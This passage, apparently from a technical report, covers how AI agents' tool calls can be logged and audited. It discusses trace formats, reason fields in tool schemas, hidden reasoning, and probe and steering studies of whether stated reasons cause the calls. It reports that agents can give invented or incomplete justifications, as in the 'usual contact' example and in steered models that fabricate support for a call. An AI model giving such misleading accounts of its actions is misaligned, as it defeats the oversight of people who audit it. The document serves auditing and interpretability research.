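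OpenTelemetry leaves content out for good reason, since prompts often contain personal data and long conversations can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems. For production systems with these concerns, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. But the version of the conventions from before their move to a new repository didn't define a common format for those references, only a to-do note to add one. That version also let software truncate messages, which saves space but may remove input a developer would need to rerun the step.

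### A format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed quickly, with changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 (Greptime, 2026). Version 1.37 reorganised the chat history because separate events for each message were too numerous in long conversations and hard to search. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span.

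OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers of the old pages to a separate repository for generative AI. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. By then, its conventions also covered planning steps and memory operations, which could eventually make it easier to follow a tool's output into a stored note. In December, Holloran found that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so attribute names can change.

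Changes to the conventions matter more for an audit log than for a cost dashboard, because someone may need to read the log years later. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the attribute that identifies the model's provider. A developer should store the version of the conventions with each trace, or a later search for the new name will miss the older records.

Support for OpenTelemetry is growing. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October, as a public beta. Other frameworks need their own instrumentation, and someone has to find the right places in the code, map each operation to the conventions, test the result and maintain it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a test of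 whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plan and the code. Wider support will produce more `execute_tool` spans, but they still won't record where a tool call's arguments came from.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a harness use tools that run on separate servers. It is a format for messages and not for logs, but it determines what the server behind a tool can record. If `send_email` ran on such a server, the harness would send it a request like this:

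```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "Dana Ruiz",
      "text": "Freight cost 412,300 euros ..."
    },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent":
        "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The request contains the tool's name and arguments, but has no field for a reason or for the source of a value. The server doesn't receive the conversation, so even a detailed log on the email server can't show why the agent chose Ruiz unless the harness sends that information.

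The `_meta` field is a free-form object for extra information, so a harness could use it to record a stated reason or a note that the recipient came from call 3. But the protocol has no agreed names for these entries, and a server that doesn't recognise them may discard them. Some developers instead add a reason field to the tool's ordinary arguments, which makes the model fill it in.

MCP does have a convention for connecting traces through `_meta`. SEP-414, one of its enhancement proposals, documents how to pass on the trace context, a short string that identifies the current trace and span (the value of `traceparent` in the request above). The email server can use this string to attach its own spans to the same trace. An investigator can then follow call 4 from the harness to the server and check, for example, whether the server sent the message. The string identifies the operation that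 made the request but doesn't record why the request was made.

Another proposal, SEP-1763, concerns interceptors, components that could inspect or change messages between the harness and a server. An interceptor would be a convenient place to log every tool call in the same form, even if different developers had written the tools. It could also reject a call that came without a reason. But it would have access only to the messages that passed through it, so it couldn't be used to check whether the model's stated reason was true or just plausible.

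SEP-1913 addresses the problem of argument sources more directly by proposing data annotations that would propagate from one message to later ones. If an outsider had written the note beside Ruiz's name, a label could mark the contact list as untrusted, and the email could inherit that label. The harness would have to decide when to pass the label on. The safest rule is to label everything the model writes after reading the list, but that would flag the freight cost as well as the recipient.

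### Intent, and links rebuilt from logs

A May 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes an architecture for auditing agents. It aims to link a user's intent to the actions that systems take. For the freight request, this would link "Send the figure to Dana" to call 4. An auditor could then establish that the user had asked for an email, but not that the user meant Ruiz.

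*AgentTrails* (2026) rebuilds the flow of data from chronological logs instead of adding fields. This is attractive because most existing logs are chronological, and nobody can record links for runs that have already finished. However, the links are inferred, so they are limited by what the log contains. In the freight request, the log is enough to trace the 412,300 back to call 2, but not to find where the 8% came from.

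The table below compares how the three formats can record the links missing from the freight log. An entry means that the format has a place for the information, though existing software may not fill it in.

| Format | Reason for the call | Argument source | Downstream use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT | No separate class; a stated reason may be in the stored response | No dedicated link; a developer could add W3C's derivation relation | `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links, which work best when outputs pass between steps as separate objects |
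| OpenTelemetry | An optional `reasoning` part in the model's message | No attribute; a reader can search the optional input messages for the value | Optional input messages show which later model runs received an output |
| MCP request | No field; `_meta` could hold a reason, but under no agreed name | No field; `_meta` could hold a source, and SEP-1913 proposes annotations that propagate | No field; trace context connects the call to the server's own spans |

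## How can an agent's reason be captured at the time of the call?

A developer who wants a stated reason for call 4, the email to Dana Ruiz, can look for one in the text around the call or in the model's reasoning. They can also ask the agent for one through a field in the tool's arguments, through a proxy between the agent and the tool, or in a question after the call. The arguments field is the most dependable way to get readable text tied to a specific call, though the reason may still be untrue.

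### When people had to write the reasons

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, which record a design discussion as questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. For call 4, the question would be "Which Dana?", the possible answers would be Ruiz and Okoye, and the argument for Ruiz would be that she is the usual contact. Unlike a one-line reason, this record includes the rejected answer.

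Writing all this down interrupted the designers, as it does data analysts, and the benefit often went to someone who joined the project much later.

A model can write a sentence of explanation in about a second, usually for less than a cent, so effort no longer limits what gets recorded. When explanations took effort, a blank entry suggested that nobody had a reason or could remember it. A required field that a model fills in doesn't provide that signal. An agent that makes hundreds of calls will also produce hundreds of reasons, most of them as routine as "searching for the freight file", so the main limit is now the reader's time.

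### Text before the call

The oldest method for agents is to have the model write its reasoning as ordinary text before it acts. Yao and colleagues introduced this pattern in 2022 as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. "Dana Ruiz is the usual contact for freight, so I'll send it to her" would be a typical ReAct step, and the harness would only have to save the message. Wei, Peng and colleagues object in *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (2026) that such text explains the step as a whole but not the individual arguments passed to the tool.

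According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, recent Claude models may go straight from a tool's result to the next action without writing any text, and Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates between calls than other models unless the developer asks for them.

Several recent Claude models can also write progress updates, which are notes on what the model just found and what it will do next. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a coding agent writes "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" and names the file it is about to edit. This is close to a reason for the edit, and it comes immediately before the call, so a reader can tell which call it explains.

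However, the model writes these notes for the person watching, can skip any of them, and writes fewer in long chains of calls. The developer receives only a summary of each note, and on most of these models the summary is empty unless the developer changes a setting.

### The model's reasoning text

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers or calls a tool. This text would be the obvious place to look for the choice between Ruiz and Okoye, but the largest providers don't release it. Going by Anthropic, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's *Gemini thinking* and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, developers can store the following:

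| Models | Full text | Summary | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | No | On request; empty by default | Yes |
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | On request, if the model supports it | Yes, when OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request; sometimes empty | Yes |
| gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

Claude models used to return more of their reasoning. The AWS guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Newer Claude models omit the summary by default. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the saved logs of a coding session to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

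Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking* that it encrypts Claude's reasoning mainly to stop others from training rival models on it, since those models could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It says encryption also hides any private information in the reasoning from anyone who obtains a leaked transcript.

The readable text in a record of reasons may not be the agent's own. Anthropic has a different model write the summary of the agent's reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. If the log for call 4 contained the summary "Chose Dana Ruiz as the freight contact", an investigator couldn't tell whether the original reasoning also mentioned Okoye. A log should label this text as a summary so that readers don't quote it as the agent's words.

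These records can also have gaps. Claude can skip thinking on a simple request, which leaves no thinking block to store, and Google warns that a Gemini summary may be empty for the same reason. OpenAI's older o3 model had a worse gap for this purpose, because its summaries sometimes went missing, particularly when the request included tools. A reply apparently from OpenAI staff confirms this in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*.

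Even a complete set of blocks may not include one for every call. When Gemini requests several tool calls at once, it attaches a signature only to the first, according to Google's *Thought signatures*. If the assistant had looked up Dana and opened a file in the same step, the log would contain one encrypted block for both calls.

An investigator can't read an encrypted block, but it is still worth storing because the harness can send it back later to give the model its earlier reasoning as input. On four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic allows this only from the account that created the block or one linked to it, so an outside auditor couldn't do it with a copy of the log. The API also checks that the conversation before the block is unchanged. If a developer rewrites the freight request and replays the run, the old blocks will cause an error unless the developer lets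 the API drop them.

Developers who need the full reasoning text can run an open-weight model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recommends that servers return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it. It also recommends removing old reasoning from the model's input once the model has given a final answer, so the harness should save the reasoning when it arrives.

### A reason field in the tool's schema

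The arguments of a tool call don't have this problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes that tool inputs are never summarised, so whatever the model writes there reaches the harness intact. A developer can therefore add an argument whose only purpose is to hold a reason. For `send_email`, the tool's schema, which lists the arguments it accepts, could look like this:

```
"properties": {
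  "toolcall_reason": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "Fill this in first. In two sentences, explain
      why this email is needed and what in the conversation
      identifies the recipient. Name any other candidates.
      If nothing identifies the recipient, write 'not established'."
  },
  "to":   { "type": "string" },
  "text": { "type": "string" }
},
"required": ["toolcall_reason", "to", "text"]
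```

The model might then write call 4 as:

```
{
  "toolcall_reason": "The user asked for the freight figure to go to
    Dana. Dana Ruiz is the usual contact for freight; the other
    match was Dana Okoye.",
  "to": "Dana Ruiz",
  "text": "Freight cost 412,300 euros in the third quarter, ..."
}
```

The harness saves the whole object under `call_4`, removes the reason and passes the other two values to the email tool. An auditor could then search the run for any mention of a usual contact and find none. The reason might still be false, but unlike "Sending the email as requested", it contains a specific claim that someone can check.

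The field name `toolcall_reason` comes from *ToolRegistry* (Ding and Stevens, 2026), a library that manages tools for agents. The library can add this field to every tool's schema, ask the model to fill it in before the other arguments, and remove it before the tool runs. The feature is off by default, but a developer can turn it on for all tools or only some. Turning it on for `send_email` but not for `search_files` would spare readers most of the dull entries.

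ToolRegistry also has an execution log, but it is a ring buffer, which overwrites its oldest entries when full. Anyone who wants to keep the reasons for an audit should copy them elsewhere before they are stripped.

### Think-Augmented Function Calling

Ding and Stevens took the idea from Wei and colleagues, who call their extra argument `think`. They define it with two formulas. If *f* is the original tool and *f′* is the version with the extra argument, then:

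```
f′(args, think) = f(args)
```

In other words, the text in `think` makes no difference to what the tool does with a given set of arguments. It can still make a difference to which arguments the model writes:

```
Pr(args, think | x, C) = Pr(think | x, C) × Pr(args | x, C, think)
```

Here *x* is the user's input and *C* is the context, such as the conversation so far and the tool descriptions. The model first produces a reason from the input and the context, then produces the arguments from all three.

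One reason may not be enough for a tool with several arguments. Wei and colleagues give the example of a database query, where the choice of table and the choice of filter need separate justifications. Their method can replace a plain value with a pair, so that the recipient of the email would become:

```
"to": { "think": "Dana Ruiz is the usual contact for freight.",
        "value": "Dana Ruiz" }
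```

A score between 0 and 1 decides which arguments get a reason of their own. It combines how much the argument depends on others, how complex its data type is and how strict its validation rules are:

```
score = σ(α₁ · dependence + α₂ · type + α₃ · constraint)
```

The α values are weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues ask for a separate reason when the score exceeds 0.6. An argument that scores zero on all three measures still gets 0.5, because σ(0) is 0.5. The weighted sum must exceed about 0.41 for the score to pass 0.6.

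This rule would probably miss the most important argument in call 4, the recipient. The recipient's score would be low because it is plain text and doesn't depend on the other argument. The recipient was hard to choose because the user's message was ambiguous, but the score doesn't account for the conversation. A developer could simply require a reason for any argument that determines who receives data or money.

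Wei and colleagues tested the method on ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 real web services, using seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of tasks that the models completed within ten tool calls rose by an average of 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o went from 57.5% to 59.2%. The models ran inside ReAct both with and without the method, so the improvement was in addition to any benefit from ordinary reasoning before each step.

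GPT-4o compared the arguments from the two versions in 1,000 cases per model. It preferred those written with `think` in 62% to 76% of cases and those written without it in about 18% on average, mostly for simple tools with one argument. The two-point gain is much smaller than this difference, which suggests that many of the preferred arguments did not affect whether the task succeeded.

Some of the gain may not come from giving a reason, because Wei and colleagues also refined the wording of the `think` field over five rounds of feedback. The models are also old, and the field may help a current reasoning model less because it already works through a problem before it writes a call. The experiment is encouraging evidence that the field doesn't harm accuracy, but Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons were true.

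### What the field costs

The direct overhead of writing reasons is small. An agent that writes a 40-token reason for each of 300 calls produces 12,000 extra tokens of output, and the reasons also take up room in the model's input.

A bigger problem is that some models may refuse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that block requests for a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. It lists a "reasoning, thinking, or trace field" in a tool input as a common cause, and wording in the tool's description can trigger a refusal. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output, and it doesn't recommend another model for retrying them.

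A `think` field for the model's decision process seems to fit that description. Anthropic still allows developers to request a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of actions. The `send_email` schema above is close to this, because the model has to state what in the conversation identifies the recipient. Developers should still test the wording on the model they intend to use. The restriction probably improves the record a little, because evidence is easier to check than an account of the model's thoughts.

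### Why the reason should come first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If `toolcall_reason` comes before `to` and the model writes "Dana Ruiz is the usual contact" there, it is very likely to enter Ruiz as the recipient. If the reason comes last, it can only explain a recipient the model has already written.

Wei and colleagues' second formula doesn't guarantee the better order. The rules of probability allow the same quantity to be split the other way:

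```
Pr(args, think | x, C) = Pr(args | x, C) × Pr(think | x, C, args)
```

This describes a model that writes the arguments and then explains them. Both equations are always true, so whether the reason could have shaped the arguments depends on which the model writes first. Field order has no meaning in JSON, the format of the call, and software may rearrange the fields when it saves the call, so the log should keep the original text or note which field came first. Wei and colleagues also register `think` as optional, so the model may leave it out.

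Putting the reason first in the arguments lets it influence the choice, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A reasoning model may settle on Ruiz in its hidden reasoning before it begins the call, so the reason would still come after the choice. If the model does choose while writing the reason, the reader learns that `to` contains Ruiz because the model had already named her in the reason, but not why it named her. Asking for the candidates before the choice might help more, since the model would have to write "Okoye" before it chose Ruiz.

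A reason that can shape the arguments can also change what the agent does. The gains on ToolBench are evidence of this. If a developer turns on the reason field only to investigate a strange email, the agent may not behave quite as it did when it sent the email. The log should therefore record whether the field was on.

### A reason given to a proxy

A company can't always change the schema of every tool, especially when its staff use commercial agents. It can instead route calls through a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the tools. MCPProxy's *Intent Declaration* describes one for tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Instead of calling a tool directly, the agent calls one of three wrappers, for actions that read, write or destroy data. Call 4 would look roughly like this:

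```
{
  "name": "call_tool_write",
  "arguments": {
    "name": "mail:send_email",
    "args_json": "{\"to\": \"Dana Ruiz\", \"text\": \"...\"}",
    "intent_data_sensitivity": "internal",
    "intent_reason": "Sending the freight figure to Dana at the
      user's request"
  }
}
```

The reason can be up to 1,000 characters long, and MCPProxy keeps it in an activity log for later audits. For call 4, the sensitivity label might be more useful than the reason, because an auditor could search for data labeled "internal" that went to outside addresses.

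In MCPProxy, both `intent` fields are optional, so a model can omit the reason. MCPProxy's examples also place the reason after the arguments, so a model that follows them will explain values it has already written.

MCPProxy checks the kind of action but has no similar check for the reason. By default, it rejects a call if the agent uses the read wrapper for a tool that its server marks as destructive. In one of its examples, the reason given for deleting a repository is "User confirmed deletion of test repository". An auditor would have to check that claim of authority against the agent's own trace.

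### Asking the agent afterwards

The easiest method is to wait until somebody has a question, then ask the agent, "Why did you send it to Dana Ruiz?" This needs no new field and no extra work for calls that nobody asks about. But the agent answers after sending the email, so the answer can't have influenced the choice.

A model asked later why it called a tool may no longer have its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 don't receive reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models do if the harness has kept it. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the input for newer Claude models but removes it for some older ones. If the developer asks a different model, that model may be unable to read the encrypted reasoning blocks. Without the earlier reasoning, the answer is a guess from the visible transcript, which the developer could have made without asking.

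Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in full may trigger the same refusal as a `think` field. An alternative is to ask for evidence, as in "What in this conversation identified Dana Ruiz as the recipient?" For call 4, the correct answer is that nothing did.

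## Does the stated reason show what caused the call?

An agent's stated reason can be part of what caused a tool call, but the text alone doesn't show whether it was. For example, an agent might write "Dana Ruiz is the usual contact for freight" and then email Ruiz, whether or not the sentence led to the email. In several experiments on open models, researchers could predict whether a model would call a tool before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed a model into the opposite choice, it often wrote a justification for that choice. But other experiments found decisions that formed while the model was reasoning, and changing the reasoning text changed what the model did.

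### Reading and steering a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, the model's activations, are its working state. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them. To build one for tool calls, researchers collect activations from many runs and note whether each run ended in a call. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for runs with a call and low for runs without one. If *x* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights, the probe's estimate of the probability of a call is:

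```
p = σ(w · x)
```

Here σ is again the logistic function. Researchers test the probe on runs they didn't train it on, usually by measuring AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random run with a call above a random run without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A high score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the call, but the model might not use that information. Activation steering tests this by changing the activations as the model runs:

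```
v  = (average x in runs with a call) − (average x in runs without one)
x′ = x + αv
```

A positive α should push the model towards a call, and a negative α should push it away. If these pushes change the model's choices but a random push of the same size doesn't, then the direction *v* has some influence on them.

### A decision before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to ask whether reasoning models think before they decide. They studied two small open models, Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion parameters) and GLM-Z1-9B (about 9 billion). In one of their tests, When2Call, the right response to a request may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The other test, taken from the common tool-calling benchmark BFCL, mixed simple requests that a tool could handle with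 requests that none of the available tools fitted.

Just before the first reasoning token, the probes could already predict whether the model would call a tool. Their AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both tests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It fell when the reasoning was about 5% complete, then returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did.

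Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models on 100 new examples for each combination of model, test and direction. At the strongest setting, these shares of the decisions flipped:

| Model and test | Call removed | Call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Their abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%, though the lowest figure at full strength is 11%. As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped none of the decisions. The tool direction therefore affects the choice, although GLM-Z1-9B's decision stayed the same in most of the When2Call examples.

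### Reasons for an imposed choice

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that the tool can't play music and tells the user so. When steered towards a call, it again reasons that the tool can't play music, but then writes, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and calls the tool. A log of this run would show a reason and a call that follows from it, but not the steering that produced both.

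Esakkiraja and colleagues asked two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare each steered response with the normal one and put the change into one of six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on the category for 58 of the calls that steering added. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it with a weak argument, as in the baby Shark example.

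Invention was much rarer when steering removed a call. The judges agreed on 27 such cases for the same model and test, and in 18 of them the main change was more hedging and second-guessing. One user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model searched for one. Under steering, the model's reasoning was nearly three times as long and included doubts about whether the city needed a state, and the model asked the user for more details.

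The judges knew which response came from the steered model and which way the researchers had pushed it, so they may have been too ready to find rationalisation. Still, the invented support looks a lot like the "usual contact" in the freight example. Checking the trace would show that nothing supported that reason, but it wouldn't show what had caused the choice.

### What the early signal might be

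A probe can predict a call without detecting a decision, because the request alone may be enough to predict the call. In the BFCL test, a probe could score well by detecting that none of the tools fitted the request. The usual check is to train another predictor on the text alone and compare the two, but the main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include this comparison.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a separate text model given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the tool-calling model's activations did. They then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's choice even though the request stayed the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the activations matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. Qwen 3 4B tied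 at 76 each, and Llama 3.1 8B's result of 92 to 80 fell short of the threshold they had set in advance. By this test, only Gemma's activations tracked the model's own choice beyond what the request implied.

The signal might also show that a tool is needed, which is different from a decision to use one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions without tools and labelled a tool as necessary wherever the model failed. Probes on the activations before the reply predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, in models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes did better than the models' own verbal judgements when the models were prompted to reason about whether they needed a tool.

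However, the models often acted against this signal. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have answered directly. Sun and colleagues conclude that models encode whether they need a tool but fail to act on that information. Information can therefore be easy to read from the activations without determining what the agent does. A probe for the decision itself needs labels based on what the model did. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes such a probe, which could read the action in most layers.

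Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, give the most detailed account of where a tendency to call tools can come from. Qwen3-8B called a coding tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. They collected 500 pairs of prompts in which changing this verb changed the response, and used 300 pairs to calculate a steering vector. On the other 200, adding the vector while the model processed the "discuss" prompts always produced a call, and subtracting it during the "write" prompts always prevented one.

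The vector also worked in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. It added a call at 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and removed 37% of the calls the model would have made. A random vector of the same size added none and removed 1.5%. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models of 4 to 24 billion parameters, though some models were easier to steer than others.

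They traced much of the tendency to the developer's prompt. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 85% for a neutral request and 0.4% for a request to discuss or explore something. Both figures fell to almost zero without the template that shows the model how to format a tool call, and rose to nearly 100% when the prompt contained only that template. So an agent may call a tool because the template made calling the default and nothing in the request suppressed it, but the agent is unlikely to mention that in its stated reason. The experiments ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning would have changed the decision.

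### Decisions that form during reasoning

Some decisions form only during the reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that follows a group conversation and must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, a probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 from the conversation text alone. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

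They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning first. For that version, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text. This control is useful because it shows that the method can detect an early decision when there is one. The high score after reasoning is weaker evidence because, as Mendi and Bent warn, a probe at that point may only detect what the model has just written.

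They therefore tested the reasoning by removing part of it. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the change came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards speaking every time, as it does when it doesn't reason at all. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards those the model made with all of it. The content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable effect. Deciding whether to speak in a synthetic conversation is similar to deciding whether to call a tool, because both are choices between acting and doing nothing.

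A decision can also form partway through the reasoning, well before the model states it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In a typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the model explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, it almost always did so after its preference had settled, typically 523 tokens later.

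In such a trace, "so I'll go left" therefore announces a choice the model has already made. But the earlier reasoning still influenced that choice. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added part of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that matched the added reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that matched the prompt 13% to 16%.

Adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct made the model switch in every case where its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. This shows that text can redirect an action, though a blunt statement of the right answer influences the model more strongly than most of what it writes for itself.

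Whether a model decides early or late may depend on how hard the task is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b, on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, their probes could predict the final answer long before another model could tell it from the reasoning text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes and the model reading the text improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-120b but still smaller than on MMLU.

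Within the DeepSeek family, larger models' final answers could also be read earlier on MMLU. If the same holds for tool calls, a strong model may decide on a routine call such as "search for the freight file" before it writes anything, and its reasoning may matter more for a difficult one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work consistent with this, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. But nobody has yet repeated the comparison by difficulty for tool calls in models of this size.

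### What a successful probe shows

Suppose the agent considers both contacts in its reasoning, writes "Okoye" and then settles on Ruiz. Just before it writes "Okoye", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that finds "Okoye" there has found the next word, and anyone who mistook it for the agent's decision would wrongly conclude that Okoye gets the email.

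Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this mistake with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They fitted two probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and one to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance, and the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

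They also report an opposite result. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, a different kind of probe predicted both, but it predicted the final answer far better. It could predict the answer even before the reasoning had mentioned any of the options. The model, task, probe and positions all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't say which change reversed the result. Their steering attempt failed its own check, and they draw no causal conclusion from it.

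This objection weakens some of the evidence on tool calls more than the rest. Esakkiraja and colleagues' predictions are near-perfect at the end of the reasoning, which is about what we would expect when the model is about to write the call. The objection applies less to their early predictions, because the reasoning in their examples begins by restating the request, many tokens before any call. The bigger worry there is that the request alone may be enough to predict the decision. In Gong and colleagues' main experiments, the next token was the start of either a call or a text reply, so predicting that token was the same as predicting the decision.

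### Why the text may still matter

The reasoning may help cause a tool call even if the model tended towards making the call before the reasoning began. The numbers in F-118 fix the total before `sum_column` runs, but the tool still has to add them up. Similarly, an early tendency may lead the model to write text that then leads to the call. A probe at the start of the reasoning would give the same result for this model as for one whose text had no effect on the call.

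Steering doesn't settle this question either. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated their vector from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and reply, so the vector could have affected the reasoning text, the final choice or both. Steering also flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first. On When2Call, it added calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. This is consistent with the reasoning text carrying part of the effect, though the longer output also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

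Sun and colleagues also used text to reduce unnecessary calls. When their probe predicted that a model didn't need a tool, they started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, they started it with a sentence saying that it did need one. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by only 1.7%. The sentence had less effect on the Llama models, but a written statement about whether a tool is needed can clearly change whether the model calls one.

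The Baby Shark example shows that a steered model can write a fluent reason for a choice that had another cause. It doesn't show how often this happens without steering, and steering may put the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. Estimating how often ordinary reasons are wrong requires tests that change one item at a time in an ordinary run.

### From whether to call to whom to email

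Most of these experiments concern whether to call a tool, but in the freight example we want to know why the agent passed "Dana Ruiz" as the recipient. Gong and colleagues say they didn't study whether a call uses the right tool or valid arguments.

Wu and colleagues got a little closer. They could switch a model from one tool to another in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on which of eight models they used, and some models then adapted the arguments to fit the new tool. But giving a model the new tool's name had a similar effect, so the steering may not have influenced the arguments directly. Their attempts to control the value of an argument failed. Another method might succeed, but there is no good evidence yet that a choice like Ruiz over Okoye can be read before the reasoning begins.

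These methods also require access to a model's activations, which is why most of the work uses small open models. A company that uses a hosted model usually can't run a probe on it and often can't read its full reasoning. The findings still give the company a reason to distrust an agent's explanation, even if it can't use these methods to check one.

### What the text leaves out

A stated reason can be true and still mislead by omitting something important. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when it changes its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and kept the cases where the reasoning didn't explicitly mention the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether the hint would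 change its answer about as well as GPT-5 nano could tell from the full text. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

For agents, it matters where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, questions along with signs of what the user preferred, such as a profile or a set of emails. The same material appeared either in the user's message or as tool output. When an answer followed the preference, a judge model checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

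All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the material came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it directly. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the material, to reduce the chance that it would have given the same answer anyway. Their test covers opinions and advice, and they wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it, so the figures may differ for an agent that sends emails.

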